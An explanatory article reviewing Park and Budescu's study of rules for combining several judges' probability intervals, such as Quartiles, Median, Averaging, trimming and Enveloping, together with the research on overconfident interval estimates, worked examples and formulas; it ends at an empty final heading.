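# Park and Budescu on combining several people's probability intervals to improve calibration

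## Why one person's probability interval is usually too narrow

In a March 2015 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Saemi Park and David Budescu of Fordham University concluded that the right rule can combine several people's ranges for an unknown number into one range that contains the true value as often as it should. They compared nine rules on published data and favoured a new one, Quartiles, which takes the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds. The work began as Park's 2014 thesis, *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve their calibration*, which compared five rules, including Quartiles. The paper added four that drop extreme answers before averaging.

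To give a probability interval, a person (the judge) names a lower and an upper bound and states how likely the true value is to lie between them. This stated probability is the target confidence. A judge who is 90% sure that the Orinoco is between 1,500 and 3,000 kilometres long has given a 90% interval. Calibration is how closely the target confidence matches the hit rate, the share of a judge's intervals that contain the true value. Measuring it takes many questions, since even a good 90% interval misses one time in ten. If a judge gives 100 intervals at 90% and only 60 contain the true value, the hit rate is 30 points below the target. The judge is overconfident, meaning the intervals are too narrow for what the judge knows. If 97 contained the true value, the judge would be underconfident.

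### The evidence

The classic evidence comes from Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), the online edition of a study that had circulated in draft since 1969. Students at Harvard Business School, who already knew the basics of decision analysis, gave five fractiles for each of ten quantities, such as the percentage of first-year students who preferred bourbon to scotch. The .25 fractile, for example, is the value that the student thinks the truth has a 25% chance of falling below. The .01 and .99 fractiles bound a 98% interval, so only 2% of the true values should fall outside it.

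*Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), reports that when Alpert and Raiffa asked one group for 98% intervals, 46% of the true values fell outside them, instead of 2%. Another group gave the .001 and .999 fractiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside, instead of one in 500. Asking for the minimum and maximum possible values did not help either (47% outside). The range from the .25 to the .75 fractile was also too narrow, holding a third of the true values instead of half. Alpert and Raiffa then had three more groups answer ten questions, read a long report on how badly they had done, which urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and answer ten more. The share of true values outside the 98% interval fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in the other, which is still more than four times what it should be.

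Ignorance of the subject does not fully explain such results. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown in which 31 people forecast 14 quantities and were given long runs of past figures, such as eight years of the consumer price index. For 11 of the quantities, an interval from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value. Yet 42% of the true values fell outside the participants' 98% intervals.

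Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Murphy and Winkler asked some of them for a 75% interval for the next day's high temperature, and in two experiments 27% and 21% of the temperatures fell outside (ideally 25%). Daily practice with feedback may well be the reason. But expertise does not seem to carry over automatically, even to a related task. Staël von Holstein asked weather forecasters and others in a similar study about temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead, and about 30% of the outcomes fell outside a range that should have missed 2%.

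### Is the narrowness real?

People can have a low hit rate even if their intervals are not too narrow on average. Random variation in width can lower the hit rate because narrowing an interval loses more hits than widening it by the same amount gains. Suppose a judge's errors follow a normal curve, and the judge makes half of the 80% intervals half as wide as they should be and the rest one and a half times as wide. The average width is exactly right, but the narrow intervals contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an overall hit rate of 71%.

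In one experiment from their 2004 study, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked University of Chicago students for 80% intervals for 50 quantities, including film takings, car prices and basketball teams' winning percentages, and gave them some relevant facts about each. They separated the effect of erratic widths from the effect of widths that were consistently too small for the accuracy of the students' information. Both contributed to overconfidence, but consistent narrowness was the main cause, and some intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval that is 40% as wide as it should be would contain the true value about 49% of the time, close to the 50% that Haran's dissertation on reducing overconfidence gives as typical of 90% intervals.

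Researchers usually pool answers to many questions, and often from many people, into one hit rate, even though some people know much more than others. Critics have argued that these differences in knowledge, plus random error, are enough to produce the standard findings without any bias. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013) tested that argument in *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*. They used a measure based on the probability that a stated interval actually covers, which carries more information than a count of hits and misses. The participants were students, professional traders and investment bankers, and the tasks ranged from general knowledge questions to real and artificial price charts. Differences in knowledge plus random error could not account for the results. The researchers also found that some people were consistently more overconfident than others, which would be odd if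 pooling caused the whole effect.

The choice of questions can also mislead. A researcher who happens to pick trick questions will make almost anyone look overconfident, and ten questions are few enough for this to matter. This is a fair criticism of some older studies, but a more recent experiment drew its questions at random and still found overconfidence.

### Explanations

The oldest explanation is anchoring. The judge starts from a single best guess and adjusts up and down to set the bounds, but not far enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this plausible, but noted that it also implies people should be underconfident when the researcher names a value and asks for the probability that the truth lies below it, because the natural anchor is then 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's data fitted this prediction, but Pitz's did not.

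Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, argued that intervals can be too narrow even when the judge's thinking is unbiased. On their account, a judge estimating the population of Burma recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and bases the interval on them. If the judge recalls four countries, the middle half of that sample becomes the 50% interval. But small samples tend to be less spread out than the full set they come from, which alone cuts the expected hit rate to 39%. The sample is also usually off centre, which lowers the rate to 34%. That is close to the one-third hit rate that Alpert and Raiffa found for their middle ranges, although nobody knows how many examples their students had in mind.

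The same small sample causes much less overconfidence when the judge is given an interval and asked how likely it is to contain the truth, because a proportion in a small sample is a nearly unbiased estimate of the proportion in the population. Hansson and colleagues tested this on 40 undergraduates. Twenty of them each produced 120 intervals for the populations of countries, at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence, and the other twenty assigned probabilities to those same intervals. The second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, where the theory implied almost none, but the first group was significantly more overconfident. When the second group then produced its own intervals, it became about as overconfident as the first. So, at least for the populations of countries, overconfidence depends greatly on how the question is asked.

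Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, argue instead that people allow too little for their own ignorance of how things vary. The commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia is uncertain both because commutes vary and because the judge does not know exactly how they vary. A well calibrated answer must therefore be wider than the true spread of commutes. In their first experiment, 594 people online distributed probability over ranges of commuting time, income, education, home price and temperature for randomly drawn American cities. The researchers scored how concentrated each answer was, from 0 (probability spread evenly over the ranges) to 1 (all in one range). The answers averaged 0.435 and the true distributions 0.404, so people had a fair idea of how much these quantities vary. But given where they had put their probability,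 they would have needed a score of 0.238 to be well calibrated.

About half of the participants learned the true median beforehand. They had less to be unsure about, but they spread their answers about as widely as the others did (0.433 against 0.437). Their calibration was better only because their answers were better located. Soll and colleagues conclude that people are aware of their ignorance but do not know how wide to make their intervals to reflect it.

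A post that Mandelkern co-wrote gives a more charitable explanation. People asked for an interval may give up some accuracy for a narrower answer that is more useful if it is right. "Between one million and one billion" is a correct but useless answer for the population of Britain. This explanation fits the gap between producing intervals and judging them. It fits the commuting experiment less well, because the researchers there didn't ask for intervals and paid for accuracy, yet stated confidence still ran about 10 points above accuracy.

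Judges may also fail to register the 90%. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that the confidence people feel in their intervals does not change with the level requested. A judge asked for 90% may therefore give an interval in which they have 60% confidence, and a hit rate of 60% would then reflect a failure to follow the instruction rather than a false belief. However, the students of Hansson and colleagues did give wider intervals at higher levels, though each student was asked for all three levels and could hardly miss the contrast. The interval is too narrow in either case, so the distinction makes little difference to anyone who has to rely on it.

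### Remedies before the answer

Most attempts to correct overly narrow intervals change how the question is asked. Soll and Klayman compared three ways of asking for an 80% interval. The simplest is to ask for both bounds at once. In the two-point format, the judge separately gives a value they are 90% sure the truth is above and a value they are 90% sure it is below, which leaves 80% between them. In the three-point format, the judge also gives a midpoint that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. With each extra question, the judge searches memory again and may recall different facts. Judges who gave a midpoint were better calibrated.

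Another format, SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), divides the whole range of possible values into bins, and the judge gives each bin a probability instead of stating bounds. To forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead, for example, people filled in nine bins from below 40°F to above 110°F. The researcher can then use these probabilities to work out an interval at any confidence level. The judge has to consider, at least briefly, values far from the one they think most likely, and Haran reports that the method reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. It did not eliminate overconfidence in the commuting experiment by Soll and colleagues, which used the same format.

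Forecasting nearer dates first can also widen people's intervals for a later date. Jain and colleagues asked MBA students in 2013 for 90% intervals for three financial indicators three months ahead. Some students forecast that date directly, while others first forecast one month and then two months ahead. The second group gave significantly wider intervals for the three-month date, perhaps because they had noticed their uncertainty growing.

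One could also ask the question in the same way and widen the judge's intervals afterward, using past questions to estimate how much too narrow they are. Lichtenstein and colleagues were wary of this. The past questions must match the new ones in difficulty, and a judge who suspects the correction may adjust for it. The method also requires a track record, which does not exist for many forecasts.

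### Combining answers afterwards

Combining several judges' answers doesn't require a record of their past accuracy or any change in how they make their estimates. The idea comes from work on single-number estimates, where it is called the wisdom of crowds. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that when visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, their median guess was 1,207 pounds, close to the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

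Averages do well because of bracketing, meaning that the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110, their errors are 20 and 10, or 15 on average. The mean of their guesses is 95, which is off by only 5 because the errors partly cancel. If they guess 110 and 130 instead, the mean is 120, and its error of 20 equals their average error. So the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the two guesses, and it is often smaller. But Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors of experts' point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so that very large errors are fairly common, and showed by simulation that averages of such numbers may never stabilize, however many are added.

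The obvious way to combine intervals is to average the lower bounds and average the upper bounds. Say one judge answers 40 to 60, another answers 70 to 90, and the truth is 66. Both miss, but the averaged interval runs from 55 to 75 and contains the truth. The judges' midpoints bracket the truth, so averaging improves the centre. It doesn't widen the interval, because the width of the averaged interval is always the mean of the individual widths. Averaging narrow intervals therefore gives a narrow interval in a better place, much as knowing the median did for the people in the commuting experiment.

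How far a better centre can make up for a narrow width depends on how much error the judges share. Suppose each judge's 90% interval is 40% as wide as it should be and errors are normal, so that each judge alone has a hit rate of 49%. If the judges' errors were independent, averaging seven such intervals would raise the hit rate to 90%. But people read the same newspapers and share misconceptions, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, averaging four intervals gives a hit rate of 59%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 65%. Averaging also ignores what the judges' disagreement reveals. When one judge says 40 to 60 and the other says 70 to 90, the gap suggests that the combined interval should be wider than 20. Rules that reach towards the outer bounds, like Quartiles, use this information.

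## The rules for combining intervals, step by step

Suppose eight people give 90% intervals for the length of the Orinoco in kilometres: 1,000–1,400, 1,200–1,500, 1,300–1,900, 1,500–1,800, 1,600–2,200, 1,800–2,400, 2,000–2,600 and 500–6,000. The river is about 2,140 kilometres long. Four of the eight intervals contain that figure, though one of them is so wide that it was almost certain to. The judges are invented, but Glaser, Langer and Weber asked their participants the same question.

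### The nine rules

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, looked for simple rules that might do better than a plain average. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, took four rules from an earlier draft of that paper and added five.

Averaging takes the mean of the eight lower bounds and the mean of the eight upper bounds, which gives 1,362.5–2,475. One extreme answer can change the result a lot. Without the judge who said 500–6,000, the averaged interval would be 1,486–1,971 and would not contain the true value.

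The Median rule protects against this. The median of eight numbers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so the combined interval is 1,400–2,050. The interval would be the same if the cautious judge had said 60,000 instead of 6,000.

Enveloping addresses overconfidence directly by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Here that gives 500–6,000, with both bounds coming from the same judge.

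Probability averaging is a less drastic way to get a wider interval. As usually described, it treats each judge's interval as the middle 90% of a normal distribution, averages the eight distributions and takes a new 90% interval from the result. Park and Budescu print a different formula, which gives 918–2,919 here.

Park and Budescu proposed the Quartiles rule because, in the earlier work, Enveloping had overshot the target and the other rules had fallen short. The combined interval runs from the lower quartile of the lower bounds to the upper quartile of the upper bounds. With eight judges, the lower quartile is the median of the four lowest lower bounds (500, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,300), which is 1,100. The upper quartile is the median of the four highest upper bounds, which is 2,500. Some software interpolates differently and would give 1,150–2,450. Park and Budescu apply the rule only to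 groups of at least four.

The other four additions are trimmed averages, introduced to deal with judges who overapply Alpert and Raiffa's advice to spread their extremes and give absurdly wide intervals. Symmetric trimming drops the lowest and the highest values of each bound and averages the rest. Asymmetric trimming drops only the lowest lower bounds and the highest upper bounds. Park and Budescu tried each method twice, dropping 10% or 25% of the values from each trimmed end.

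With eight judges, 25% is two values but 10% is less than one, so the 10% versions depend on how the cutoff is applied. Park and Budescu describe dropping everything beyond the 10th percentile, which removes one value. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, round down instead, which would remove none.

| Rule | Combined interval | Width | Contains 2,140? |
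|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1,362.5–2,475 | 1,112.5 | Yes |
| Median | 1,400–2,050 | 650 | No |
| Enveloping | 500–6,000 | 5,500 | Yes |
| Probability averaging (printed formula) | 918–2,919 | 2,001 | Yes |
| Quartiles | 1,100–2,500 | 1,400 | Yes |
| Symmetric trimming, 10% | 1,400–2,067 | 667 | No |
| Symmetric trimming, 25% | 1,400–2,075 | 675 | No |
| Asymmetric trimming, 10% | 1,486–1,971 | 486 | No |
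| Asymmetric trimming, 25% | 1,567–1,867 | 300 | No |

The last column doesn't show which rule is best, because a single hit or miss can't measure calibration. The widths are more informative, since they result from how the rules work and not from where the true value fell.

### Three of the rules as votes

Enveloping, Quartiles and Median are easier to compare by counting the judges whose bounds allow a given value. All eight judges put their lower bound below a length of 2,300, and three put their upper bound above it. Three out of eight is more than a quarter but less than half, so 2,300 is inside the Quartiles interval and outside the Median interval. Only one judge's upper bound reaches 3,000, so only Enveloping includes that length.

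A combined interval generally contains a value if enough judges put their lower bound at or below it and enough put their upper bound at or above it. Enveloping requires one judge for each bound, Quartiles a quarter of the judges, and Median half. Interpolation can create exceptions when the number of judges only just meets the requirement. For example, exactly four of the eight upper bounds reach the river's true length, but the Median rule sets its upper bound halfway between 1,900 and 2,200, at 2,050, which is slightly below the true length.

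Different judges may pass the lower and upper tests. Enveloping combines the earlier pair's intervals, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90, into 40 to 90, which contains the 66 that both judges missed.

The Enveloping rule misses only if every judge misses on the same side. The Quartiles rule misses if more than three quarters of the judges miss on the same side, and the Median rule misses if more than half do. Misses in opposite directions therefore do much less harm than misses in the same direction.

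Any value that passes the test with half the judges also passes it with a quarter, and any value that passes with a quarter also passes with one judge. So the Median interval always lies inside the Quartiles interval, which always lies inside the Enveloping interval. For the same groups and questions, the hit rate of Quartiles therefore can't be lower than that of Median or higher than that of Enveloping. This order is guaranteed in any data set, but which rule's hit rate is closest to the target is not.

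Larger groups make the Quartiles and Median intervals more stable but tend to widen the Enveloping interval, which another judge can never narrow. If the lower bounds follow a normal curve, the lowest of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below. As the group grows, the lower quartile settles at about 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, and the median settles at the mean.

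None of these three rules guarantees a 90% hit rate or takes the target confidence into account. If the same eight people had given the same numbers as 50% intervals, the combined intervals would be identical. A rule's hit rate depends on how narrow the judges' intervals are and how much error the judges share.

Suppose, as before, that the judges' 90% intervals are 40% as wide as they should be and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With very many judges, Averaging and Median still reach a hit rate of only 65%, while Quartiles levels off at 89%. Quartiles comes this close to 90% by luck, because its hit rate depends on the correlation and on how well calibrated the judges are. If the correlation is 0.8, the judges disagree less, the quartiles lie closer to the medians, and the hit rate is only 72%. If the correlation is 0.2, the hit rate is above 99%. It would also be above 99% at a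 correlation of 0.5 if the judges were well calibrated. Quartiles adds width in proportion to the judges' disagreement, which is the right amount only for some combinations of narrowness and shared error.

### Trimming in the wrong direction

Asymmetric trimming, as Park and Budescu define it, drops the lowest lower bounds, which raises the mean of those that remain, and the highest upper bounds, which lowers theirs. The resulting interval must therefore lie inside the one from plain Averaging or match it, so trimming cannot raise the hit rate for the same group of judges. It is suited to judges whose intervals are too wide, not too narrow.

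Later papers call this exterior trimming, and Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, describe it as a method for intervals that are too wide. Interior trimming is for intervals that are too narrow, and drops the highest lower bounds and the lowest upper bounds. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, credit both versions to Gaba and colleagues. With the eight judges, interior trimming at 25% drops 1,800 and 2,000 from the lower bounds and 1,400 and 1,500 from the upper bounds, and gives about 1,183–2,817. Interior trimming never gives a narrower interval than Averaging.

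Park and Budescu found that symmetric trimming beats the kind of asymmetric trimming that narrows the combined interval. They did not test interior trimming, which widens it, so how that would have done remains open. Their reason for trimming is understandable, since nobody wants one person's interval of 500–6,000 to dominate. But in a group of overconfident judges, the few wide intervals also keep the average from being even narrower. Symmetric trimming partly avoids this problem because it also removes bounds from the inner ends.

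Exterior trimming can put the lower bound above the upper one. In the example, trimming half of the values leaves lower bounds with a mean of 1,725 and upper bounds with a mean of 1,650. When this happened in their data, Taylor and Taylor replaced both bounds with the mean of the two, which leaves an interval of zero width.

Maximum symmetric trimming leaves only the middle value of each bound, which is the Median rule. Maximum interior trimming leaves the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, which is Enveloping. The amount of interior trimming therefore sets a point between Averaging and Enveloping, much as Quartiles is a fixed point between Median and Enveloping.

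Park and Budescu also seem to have calculated the trimmed averages in an odd order, trimming the whole pool of judges before forming groups. Of the 95 judges in the data from Glaser and colleagues, they report using 85 and 71 for the two asymmetric versions and 75 and 47 for the two symmetric ones. If they did trim first, a "group of two" would benefit from everyone else's answers, which a real group of two would not have, because those answers determined which values counted as extreme.

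### Two versions of Probability averaging

The formula that Park and Budescu print for 90% intervals starts by turning each interval into a normal distribution. The centre is the midpoint of the interval. The standard deviation is the width divided by 3.29, because the middle 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For n judges with lower bounds Lᵢ and upper bounds Uᵢ, the combined centre and standard deviation are

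μ̄ = (1/n) Σ (Lᵢ + Uᵢ)/2

σ̄ = √[(1/n) Σ ((Uᵢ − Lᵢ)/3.29)²]

and the combined interval runs from μ̄ − 1.645σ̄ to μ̄ + 1.645σ̄. The centre is the same as under Averaging. The width is the root mean square of the judges' widths, which is never smaller than their mean and is much larger when a few judges give very wide intervals. That is why the formula gives a width of 2,001 in the Orinoco example, against 1,112.5 for Averaging.

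The midpoints of the judges' intervals affect only the centre of the combined interval. If two judges say 90–110 and 190–210, the combined interval is 140–160, which is exactly as wide as each of theirs even though the two are far apart.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* that when the judges' distributions are averaged, the variance of the result is the mean of the judges' variances plus the variance of their midpoints. The printed formula contains only the first term. In the two-judge case, each judge's standard deviation is about 6 and each midpoint is 50 away from their mean, so the missing variance of the midpoints is nearly all of the total.

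The 90% interval runs from the value with 5% of the averaged probability below it to the value with 5% above it. Almost all of the probability at the low end comes from the judge who said 90–110. That judge's distribution has half the weight, so the lower bound is its 10th percentile, about 92. By the same reasoning, the upper bound is about 208, which makes the interval nearly six times as wide as 140–160.

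Taylor and Wang describe the rule of Gaba and colleagues as this second procedure, which fits a normal distribution to each interval and then averages the probabilities. Park and Budescu's account of the earlier draft also suggests this reading. The draft included a hybrid rule that took its centre from Averaging and its width from Probability averaging. Under the printed formula, those two rules already share a centre, so the hybrid would have been identical to Probability averaging. The hybrid makes sense only if the centres can differ, as they can when distributions are averaged. In the Orinoco example, averaging the distributions gives about 1,131–3,673, whose midpoint is 2,402, while the mean of the judges' midpoints is 1,919. The hybrid would give about 647–3,190.

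So Gaba and colleagues very probably averaged distributions. It is harder to tell which version Park and Budescu computed. Two clues suggest the printed formula, though neither is decisive. A footnote mentions the estimated mean and variance of "the best fitting normal distributions", and the rule performed weakly on the data from Soll and Klayman, where its hit rate stayed at or below 65%, as did those of Averaging and Median. If disagreement between judges had widened the combined intervals, one would expect the rule's hit rate to exceed the other two by more. Judgment and Decision Making (2015) posted the code and data with the paper, and it would be worth checking the code before relying on the Probability averaging results.

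### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The difference between 140–160 and 92–208 reflects an older disagreement about how to average probability distributions. Each judge's view can be drawn as a curve that shows, for every value, the probability that the truth lies below it. One method averages the judges' probabilities at a given value. At 100, one judge says 50% and the other practically 0%, so the average is 25%. The other method averages the values, called quantiles, that the judges assign to a given probability. At 5%, these are 90 and 190, so the average is 140. The bounds of a 90% interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the Averaging rule is quantile averaging at two points.

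Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two approaches in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Both give distributions with the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. For forecasts of economic growth and inflation, their results favoured averaging quantiles.

The case for averaging quantiles rather than probabilities is strongest when the individual forecasts are good. If every judge is well calibrated but they differ somewhat, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. Its centre is better than a typical judge's, but its spread includes all of their disagreement. If the judges are overconfident, however, the extra width helps correct for this, and averaging quantiles may leave the result too narrow.

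In the two-judge example, the quantile average is 140–160, a range that both judges consider practically impossible. This result is sensible if the truth lies between their estimates, but absurd if one judge is right and the other is wrong. Averaging probabilities instead keeps two separate humps, around 100 and 200, with almost nothing in between. Neither method shows which situation the judges are in.

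Evidence from expert judgement favours averaging probabilities. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies and found that a test at the 5% level would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them, when about two or three rejections would be expected if the averages were accurate. Results in other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite two studies of electricity prices in which averaging probabilities was more accurate, another in which averaging quantiles was, and a study of wave heights in which they did about equally well. They propose a compromise between the two methods, chosen using past data. A group without a track record can't choose it this way and has to guess how overconfident its members are. The Median rule avoids the choice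 between probabilities and quantiles, because taking the median of either gives the same distribution.

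## What the re-analysis found, and when Quartiles fails

To test the nine rules, Park and Budescu chose two published studies with many judges, many questions, both bounds of every interval and the true values. The first, by Glaser and colleagues, included 33 traders at a large German bank and 62 advanced students of banking and finance at the University of Mannheim. Park and Budescu excluded another 13 students who had left too many answers blank. The judges gave 90% intervals for ten general knowledge questions, such as the weight of an empty Boeing 747, and ten questions on economics and finance, such as how many cars BMW sold in March 2001.

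The second was Soll and Klayman's experiment in Chicago, where students gave 80% intervals with some relevant facts in front of them. Missing data and a programming error in the original study left 25 of the 33 students and 48 of the 50 questions. Some students had used the simple format and others the two-point format, but Park and Budescu report the results for both formats together.

Park's thesis used these two data sets. The paper added a third as a warning, because the judges in it were already fairly well calibrated. That data set comes from *Coherence and Consistency of Investors’ Probability Judgments* (Budescu and Du, 2007), in which 63 graduate business students at the University of Illinois saw a year of monthly prices for each of 40 unnamed stocks. The students then gave intervals for each stock's price three months after the year ended. Their 90% intervals contained the actual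 price 82% of the time.

### Grouping and scoring

For the German data, Park and Budescu drew 64 of the 95 judges at random and scored them as individuals. They then split the same 64 into 32 pairs, 16 groups of four and so on, up to a single group of 64. For each group, they combined the intervals under each rule and counted how many of the combined intervals contained the true value. They repeated this with 100 random draws. Because every group size uses the same 64 people, a change in the hit rate between pairs and groups of four comes from the grouping, not from a larger pool of information. The Chicago data allowed groups of up to 16, and the stock data groups of up to 32.

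An average hit rate can hide large differences between groups, so Park and Budescu also calculated a mean squared error around the target. If n groups have hit rates Pᵢ with mean P̄, and the target is T, then

(1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − T)² = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² + (P̄ − T)²

The first term on the right is the variance between groups, and the second is the squared bias. Suppose the target is 90% and two groups have hit rates of 70% and 90%. Their squared errors are 400 and 0, which average 200. The squared bias is 100, because the mean hit rate of 80% is 10 points too low, and the variance is also 100, because each group is 10 points from the mean.

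This measure penalizes wide intervals very little. A hit rate can exceed a 90% target by at most 10 points, so a rule that always gave the interval "between zero and infinity" would have an error of only 100, whereas individual judges with a 33% hit rate have a squared bias of about 3,250.

The Q-score, which Jose and Winkler proposed in 2009, does penalise width. For an interval from L to U with target confidence 1 − α, and a true value x, it is

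Q = −(α/2)(U − L) − max(L − x, 0) − max(x − U, 0)

Scores closer to zero are better. A 90% interval loses 0.05 points for each unit of width and 1 point for each unit by which it misses the true value. In the Orinoco example, the Quartiles interval of 1,100–2,500 contains the river's length of 2,140, so it loses points only for its width (0.05 × 1,400) and scores −70. The Median interval of 1,400–2,050 loses 32.5 for its width and 90 for its miss, and scores −122.5. The Enveloping interval also contains the river's length, but it is so wide that it scores −275, worse than the Median interval.

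The penalties also reward people for giving honest bounds. Raising the upper bound by one kilometre always adds 0.05 to the penalty, but removes 1 if the river is longer still, so it improves the expected score only while the chance that the river is longer is above 5%. People therefore get the best expected score by leaving a 5% chance that the true length is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above.

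### Hit rates

| | German traders and students | Chicago students | Illinois students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Individuals | 33% (general), 22% (finance) | 65% or less | 82% |
| Averaging | Far below target | Never above 65% | Near target |
| Median | Far below target | Never above 65% | Nearest to target |
| Probability averaging | Good in one domain, too high in the other | Never above 65% | Above target from k = 4 |
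| Quartiles | Between Median and Enveloping | 81.5% at k = 8, 83% at k = 16 | Above target from k = 4 |
| Enveloping | Up to 100% | Above target in large groups | 99.4% at k = 8 |

The German judges did worse on economics and finance than on general knowledge, although all of them worked in a bank or studied banking. Averaging and Median did little to help at any group size. Quartiles did much better, and its hit rate barely changed beyond four judges, so a small panel gets most of the benefit. A larger panel is still more dependable, because the variance between groups generally kept falling as group size increased.

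Averaging sometimes did worse in larger groups. Park and Budescu attribute this to differences between the random draws, but that explanation is not very convincing because each draw uses the same 64 judges at every group size. Extreme answers are a likelier cause. Suppose one of the 64 judges gives a figure so large that it ruins any average that includes it. That figure ruins one of the 32 pairs, one of the two groups of 32 and the only group of 64, so the share of ruined groups rises with group size.

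The German data did contain such answers. Skewness measures how far a distribution stretches to one side, and is zero if the distribution is symmetric. Across the 20 questions, it averaged 5.33 for the lower bounds and 6.34 for the upper bounds. The maximum possible with 95 answers is about 9.6, which occurs when 94 people give the same number and one gives a higher number.

Park and Budescu use skewness to explain why their results conflict with earlier work by Gaba and colleagues, in which Averaging beat Median among 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm. In the German data, Median did at least as well as Averaging, and better on general knowledge. In the Chicago data, where skewness averaged only 0.42 for the lower bounds and −0.32 for the upper bounds, Averaging did somewhat better than Median. Symmetric trimming, which removes extreme answers, beat both Averaging and Median in the German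 data but fell short of Quartiles.

Probability averaging had a different problem. In a few cases it gave negative lower bounds for quantities that can't be negative, because it fitted normal curves, which extend without limit in both directions. Quartiles makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Quartiles did best on the Chicago data, partly because the target there was 80%. The method ignores the target, and Langnickel and Zeisberger's work suggests that people may ignore it too. If Soll and Klayman had asked for 90% intervals and received much the same answers, Quartiles would have fallen about 8 points short of the target.

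In the stock data, the individual intervals needed only slight widening, and Quartiles widened them too much. As the groups grew, the squared bias fell and then rose under every rule except Median. The same students also gave 50% and 70% intervals. Han and Budescu (2019), who reused these data in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, note that the 50% intervals were too wide and the 70% intervals about right. Quartiles would almost certainly have made the 50% intervals worse. So the right rule can depend on the target confidence even when the judges and the questions stay the same.

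### Width

Park and Budescu compared the widths of three rules' intervals for only two of the 20 German questions, the weight of the Boeing and BMW's sales, and did not study width systematically. Enveloping gave much wider intervals in the largest groups, while the widths under Averaging and Quartiles stayed fairly constant. On the Q-score for the same two questions, Quartiles and Median did best, followed by Averaging and Probability averaging. Enveloping got rapidly worse as groups grew.

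Q-scores can't simply be averaged over all 20 questions, because some answers are in years and others in millions of customers, so Park and Budescu calculated the rank correlation between group size and Q-score for each question. The correlation is 1 if the score improves with every increase in group size and −1 if it always gets worse. Only Averaging and Quartiles had consistently positive correlations, apart from three outliers on very difficult questions. Park and Budescu count this in favour of Quartiles.

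The correlation shows whether a rule improves with group size, not how good it is. A rule that starts badly and improves slightly at each step scores 1, while a rule that is good from the start and stays the same scores about 0. Averaging did well on this test despite a hit rate far below 90%. Therefore, only two questions give direct evidence on accuracy and width together, and Quartiles and Median were both among the best on them. Dividing every bound by the true value, as Gaba and colleagues did, would have put all 20 questions on one scale. Park and Budescu mention this but do not do it.

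### Choosing a rule

Park and Budescu advise using Quartiles when most judges are highly overconfident, Median when overconfidence is low, and perhaps Enveloping when only a few judges are available. They do not say where high overconfidence ends and low begins. In their data sets with a 90% target, the individual hit rates were 22%, 33% and 82%, so there is little guidance for a panel whose members each have a hit rate of 60%.

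The dividing line between Quartiles and Median depends on how much error the judges share. Suppose, as before, that errors are normal, the intervals are equally wide and there are very many judges. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, Quartiles gets closer to 90% than Median only when individuals hit less than about 68% of the time. That line falls to 44% if the correlation is 0.2 and rises to 82% if it is 0.8. Park and Budescu leave the effect of this correlation to future work.

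Whether Enveloping suits a small group also depends on how overconfident the judges are. With a correlation of 0.5 and an individual hit rate of 49%, Enveloping reaches 75% with two judges, 89% with four and 96% with eight, so it suits a group of about four. But if individuals hit 82%, as in the stock data, Enveloping reaches 94% with only two judges. Averaging their two intervals would give 88%, which is closer to the target.

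Anyone who follows this advice needs to know how overconfident the judges are. They could be tested first on questions with known answers, but combining intervals would then lose one of its main advantages, which is that it needs no track record. The test questions must also resemble the real ones. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2005), in *Overconfidence of professionals and lay men*, found that differences between people were stable within a task but that correlations between distinct tasks were sometimes insignificant or negative, perhaps partly because some tasks measured another kind of overconfidence, such as believing oneself better than average. Still, a panel's results on general knowledge are a poor guide to how it will forecast share prices.

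With enough suitable test questions, it would be simpler to try every rule on them and keep the best one. This accounts for shared error without anyone having to estimate it.

### How far to trust the numbers

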